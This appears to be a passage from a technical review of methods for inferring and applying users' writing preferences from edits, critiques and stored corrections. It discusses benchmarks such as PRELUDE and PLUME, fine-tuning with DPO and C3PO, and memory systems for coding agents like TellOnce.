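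Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2024), in *PREDICT*, try to find out which parts of a description are right. Their method compares the user's text with a draft written under the current description, asks a language model to refine the description, and writes another draft, repeating this up to three times. It then splits the description into components and checks each one against other texts by the same user. A language model scores each text from −2 (strongly contradicts the component) to +2 (strongly confirms it). The method drops any component that averages below 0.25, provided at least two texts are available.

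Suppose the client email produces the components "write briefly" and "use formal greetings". If three other emails score +2, +1 and +2 on brevity and +2, −2 and 0 on greetings, the method keeps the first component, which averages 1.67, and drops the second, which averages 0. But we would expect the same greeting scores from someone who is formal with clients and informal with friends. Checking across examples can expose a spurious explanation, but it can also discard a true preference with a narrow scope, unless the method compares only emails of the right kind.

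Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also found several faults in PRELUDE as a benchmark. Edit cost can be almost unrelated to whether a text follows a preference. For example, two haikus about hot dogs, written from the same prompt, were 17 edits apart, while one of them was 16 edits from an ordinary sentence. Some preferences, such as "clear", described what language models do anyway, and versions of "brief" appeared in four of the five summary styles. Any draft the simulated user accepted had an edit cost of zero, so a passable draft scored as well as an excellent one.

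The most serious problem with learning from edits is that the draft influences the person editing it. In one example, the assistant wrongly used a question-and-answer format for a summary about hot dogs. The simulated user, who wanted a style for young children, simplified the words but kept the format. When it wrote a summary from scratch, it used ordinary paragraphs. The parts a user leaves unchanged are therefore poor evidence of what the user wants.

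The replacement benchmark, PLUME, has the user and the assistant write separately, then compares the two texts. It uses more distinctive preferences, such as rhyme or the style of a screenplay, and scores each component of a preference separately. The correlation between the quality of the inferred preference and the quality of the writing was stronger with the new measures, at 0.76, than with PRELUDE's, at −0.35 (a negative value is expected there because a lower edit cost is better). However, PLUME no longer tests learning from edits. The experiments also told the assistant the user and the type of text, so it did not have to work out where each preference applied.

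PREDICT scored 41 points higher than CIPHER on the writing tasks, on a scale where 0% is the score with no preference and 100% is the score with the true one. About three-quarters of that gain came from better prompts, since CIPHER with the new prompts closed most of the gap. Splitting preferences into components made results more consistent but didn't clearly improve the writing. Checking the preferences against other texts added between 1.6 and 5.2 points. Showing the model past examples worked about as well as PREDICT on emails and better on summaries, and combining the two worked best.

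The same researchers tested a successor, PROSE, on four language models in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025). The check against other texts again added less than two points. It removed vague components such as "be concise and direct", but these had little effect on the writing. Sixteen people compared the outputs and preferred PROSE combined with examples to examples alone 69% of the time. GPT-4o supplied the writing samples, so even this test didn't measure how well the method learns a real person's preferences.

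### What changes when people do the editing

In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) ran similar experiments with GPT-4o as the user and with people. Both revised summaries for a given audience, such as children watching television or busy managers. One method showed the assistant up to five earlier edits, and another kept a running list of inferred preferences.

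With simulated users, both methods beat a non-learning baseline after a single edit and then stopped improving. With people, the example-based method did not improve significantly from the first summary to the last. The running list did, but everyone in that group seemed to be deleting sentences with little or no rewriting, and Gröner and Chiou suspect that slow loading times had driven away the more careful participants. They concluded that neither method had benefited people.

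The simulated users were easier to learn from because their edits were more extreme and more consistent. Their summaries for children averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for people, who often just cut text. The assistant recorded that the user had "shortened the summary significantly" but didn't record the lengths, so later summaries were no shorter. It also said little about which parts people had removed or why. In the client email, a note that the user "made it shorter" similarly wouldn't show whether the user wanted 60 words or thought one paragraph was irrelevant.

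The study is too small to show that these methods can't work with people. Of 76 people recruited, 30 remained in the analysis, in groups of 8 to 13. The methods lacked CIPHER's retrieval step, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Still, the two experiments had opposite results on whether the methods were worth using, which is a reason to be cautious about results from simulated users alone.

### Three ways to train on an edit

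With enough edits, a company can train the model on them instead of storing descriptions. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* analyses three ways to do this. Let x be the context, y the draft, y′ the edited version, π the model in training and π₀ the original model.

**As a target text.** The model learns to write the edited version by maximising

Σ log π(y′ | x)

**As a preference.** The model learns to favour the edited version over the draft by maximising

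Σ log σ(β log [π(y′ | x) / π₀(y′ | x)] − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)])

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). This is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which applies the noisily rational model without training a separate reward model. Here β controls how strongly the training holds the model to its original behaviour.

A second model learns to predict how much users will edit a draft, and reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to write drafts that the model predicts users will edit little.

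None of these methods identifies which change the user cared about. The first two assign credit to the whole edited email, and the third reduces the edit to a number. They can separate length from tone only if the two vary independently across the edits in the data.

The theory assumes that users edit towards better text in proportion to how much better it is. If q(y′ | x, y) is the probability that the user changes y to y′, and π* is the ideal model, then

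q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x)

If the ideal model would write y′ three times as often as y, users change y to y′ three times as readily as the reverse. The theory also assumes that, whatever the draft, the user has at least some probability γ of producing the ideal text in one edit. The distribution of edited texts is then closer to the ideal than the distribution of drafts:

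distance after editing ≤ (1 − γ) × distance before editing

At most a fifth of the original distance remains when γ is 0.8, but up to nine-tenths can remain when γ is 0.1. A model that imitates the edited texts will keep that remaining distance, no matter how many edits it is trained on. γ is low when a user keeps the format of a bad draft.

Treating edits as preferences avoids this limit, because a partial improvement is still an improvement. But the drafts and edits must vary enough to show how other possible texts compare. Learning a cost works best when the cost is simple to predict and the original model already produces good texts fairly often.

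The experiments used the PRELUDE tasks and two kinds of simulated user. A strong user applied every preference in each edit, while a weak user applied a random subset. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 summary edits and 10,000 email edits, and always tested it with a strong user. The table gives the average edit cost relative to draft length, and its column headings show who supplied the training edits.

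| Method | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Target text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choice among the three | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, imitating the edits of weak users hardly helped with summaries. Training on preferences was less sensitive to partial edits, but with strong users it produced worse summaries than no training did. Adding the two losses together worked very well on summaries but poorly on emails with weak users.

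The last method tries the three trained models on new requests and increasingly uses whichever leads to the fewest edits. Its worst-case gap from the best method was the smallest, but only slightly, at 0.159 compared with 0.161 for the next smallest. The researchers didn't test learning from cost because the version they analysed was hard to implement. Results were similar when a different language model acted as the test user, but the study included no people.

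An edit by a real person may also depend on information that was not in the model's input. *Actionable Feedback* examines 30,000 medical notes that clinicians edited, and estimates that over 45% contain an edit with no support in that input. For example, a doctor may add a test result that arrived after the model wrote its draft, and a model that learns to reproduce such edits learns to invent results.

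To study the effect of training, the researchers used GPT-5.5 to edit hospital summaries, using content from summaries clinicians had written. Training on the raw edits lowered one model's accuracy rating from 3.39 to 1.94 out of 5. Undoing the unsupported edits before training largely prevented the damage. In nine of ten hospital stays, nurse practitioners judged summaries from the model trained on these filtered edits to be at least as faithful to the records as the original model's.

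The filter first divides each revision into "atomic edits", each with a single underlying intent. For the client email, it would have to classify the greeting and the exclamation mark as one edit or two. It also tries to separate improvements that any clinician would want from personal taste. Its labels matched the experts' on only 13 of 25 edits. The experts agreed unanimously on only 16, so scope can be hard to judge even for people who know the work well.

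### Critiques that spread too far

A critique such as "your emails to clients are too long" names the feature, as a rationale does in robot learning. But the assistant may still apply the critique to other kinds of request, and start giving very short answers to medical questions. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) calls this overgeneralisation.

Their method, C3PO, turns one sentence of feedback into training data:

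1. Ask GPT-4 for kinds of request to which the feedback might apply, and for example requests of each kind.
2. Ask it for near-scope requests, which look related but shouldn't change. For the client critique, one might be a request for a detailed report to the same client.
3. Add unrelated requests from an existing collection.
4. Have the model answer all of them, then revise only its answers to the relevant requests in line with the feedback.
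5. Train the model to prefer the revised answers where the feedback applies and to reproduce its original answers everywhere else.

The loss has one part for each kind of request:

L = L_DPO(relevant) + λ₁ L_copy(unrelated) + λ₂ L_copy(near-scope)

The near-scope requests keep some surface features the same while changing whether the preference applies, as moving the laptop did for the robot.

Stephan and colleagues tested 100 pieces of feedback, half written by them and half by GPT-4. In cases where the feedback applied, they scored how much more closely answers followed it than before, and in other cases, how much answers changed. The overall score averages the first number and one minus the second.

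| Method | Relevant requests (higher is better) | Other requests (lower is better) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Prompt, with reasoning about relevance first | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Imitating revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Imitating revised and unchanged answers | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| DPO on revised answers only | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
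| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

DPO alone changed the other answers more than the relevant ones, so the two copying terms were essential. C3PO had somewhat lower compliance but much less overgeneralisation. The trained model was Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, and GPT-4 did most of the scoring.

No users took part, and the test feedback was easier to interpret than much of what users write. One item began "For specific Python coding questions", which states the scope. If a user says only "too long", GPT-4 has to guess which requests the feedback covers, and C3PO then trains the model to apply it only to those requests.

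### Remembering a correction and knowing when to use it

Many assistants now store preferences as text and put them in the prompt, the approach that overgeneralised heavily in the 2024 tests. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested whether newer models can judge when a stored preference applies. Each of its 1,227 pairs keeps the preference and request the same but changes the situation, so the preference should guide only one of the two answers.

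In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. The user can afford hand-poured coffee in the first version, but in the second their wristband has only enough credit for coffee from an urn. Given four possible replies, Claude Opus 5 chose correctly both times. When it wrote its own answer to the second version, it told the user to skip the urn and get coffee elsewhere later.

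Across eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, only 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs got a suitable written answer in both situations. The models applied the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs. They did better when choosing among replies, with success rates of 24% to 66%, so some could recognise a suitable answer even when they didn't write one. A stricter prompt reduced misuse of the preference in the multiple-choice test, but the models still tended to apply it in both situations when they wrote their own answers.

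Language models wrote the situations and judged the answers. Lu and colleagues also excluded answers that offered one option for each circumstance, though a user might have found some of those answers acceptable. The exact rates could therefore differ with people, although the pattern was the same for all eight models.

Ignoring stored preferences would be the opposite mistake, so *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes both failures in its scoring guide. It counts a preference as misused only if it controls part of a decision outside its proper scope. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collects real users' judgments of answers based on profiles from their own ChatGPT conversations. It uses these judgments to predict which answers people prefer, but has not yet used them to train an assistant.

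Coding agents face the same problem when a user corrects how they work. In *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026), a reviewer's comment becomes a permanent rule only if it identifies a general kind of mistake, not a one-off typo. Each rule has fields for its scope and rationale. One rule about network security applies only when the agent registers a new internal client.

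*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) automates the task of working out what a correction was about. The system extracts the behaviour the user asked for, its conditions and exceptions, and whether it applies everywhere or only to one project. It doesn't store instructions meant for a single task, and later corrections can revise a rule. Where possible, it also writes a test for whether the agent has followed the rule. It first tries each test on examples where the rule is followed, is broken or doesn't apply.

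Zhou and colleagues tested whether stored corrections change behaviour. They extracted 142 cases from 32 long transcripts of real work with coding agents, used the cases to build 19 tasks with 29 checks, and ran six models on the tasks.

| What the agent received | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0, a general memory system | 42.5% |
| All rules in plain language | 55.0% |
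| Only the relevant rules | 54.0% |
| Relevant rules with explicit scope and tests | 70.1% |

Picking out the relevant rules made almost no difference by itself. The last row adds both explicit scope and testing, so we can't tell how much each contributed. But the agents often repeated a rule in their plans and then failed to follow it, which suggests that testing mattered.

The corrections in this test came from people, but the main evaluation used simulated users with three preference profiles. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol violated 39% of preferences with TellOnce, 82% with the next-best memory system, and 100% with no memory. Task scores were similar. A low violation rate doesn't by itself show how often an agent applied a rule where it didn't belong.

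If TellOnce can't work out the scope of a correction, it leaves the rule inactive. For the client email, this would keep "Dear" out of emails to the user's sister, but the user might have to correct the next client email too. A short question about who the greeting was for could prevent both mistakes.
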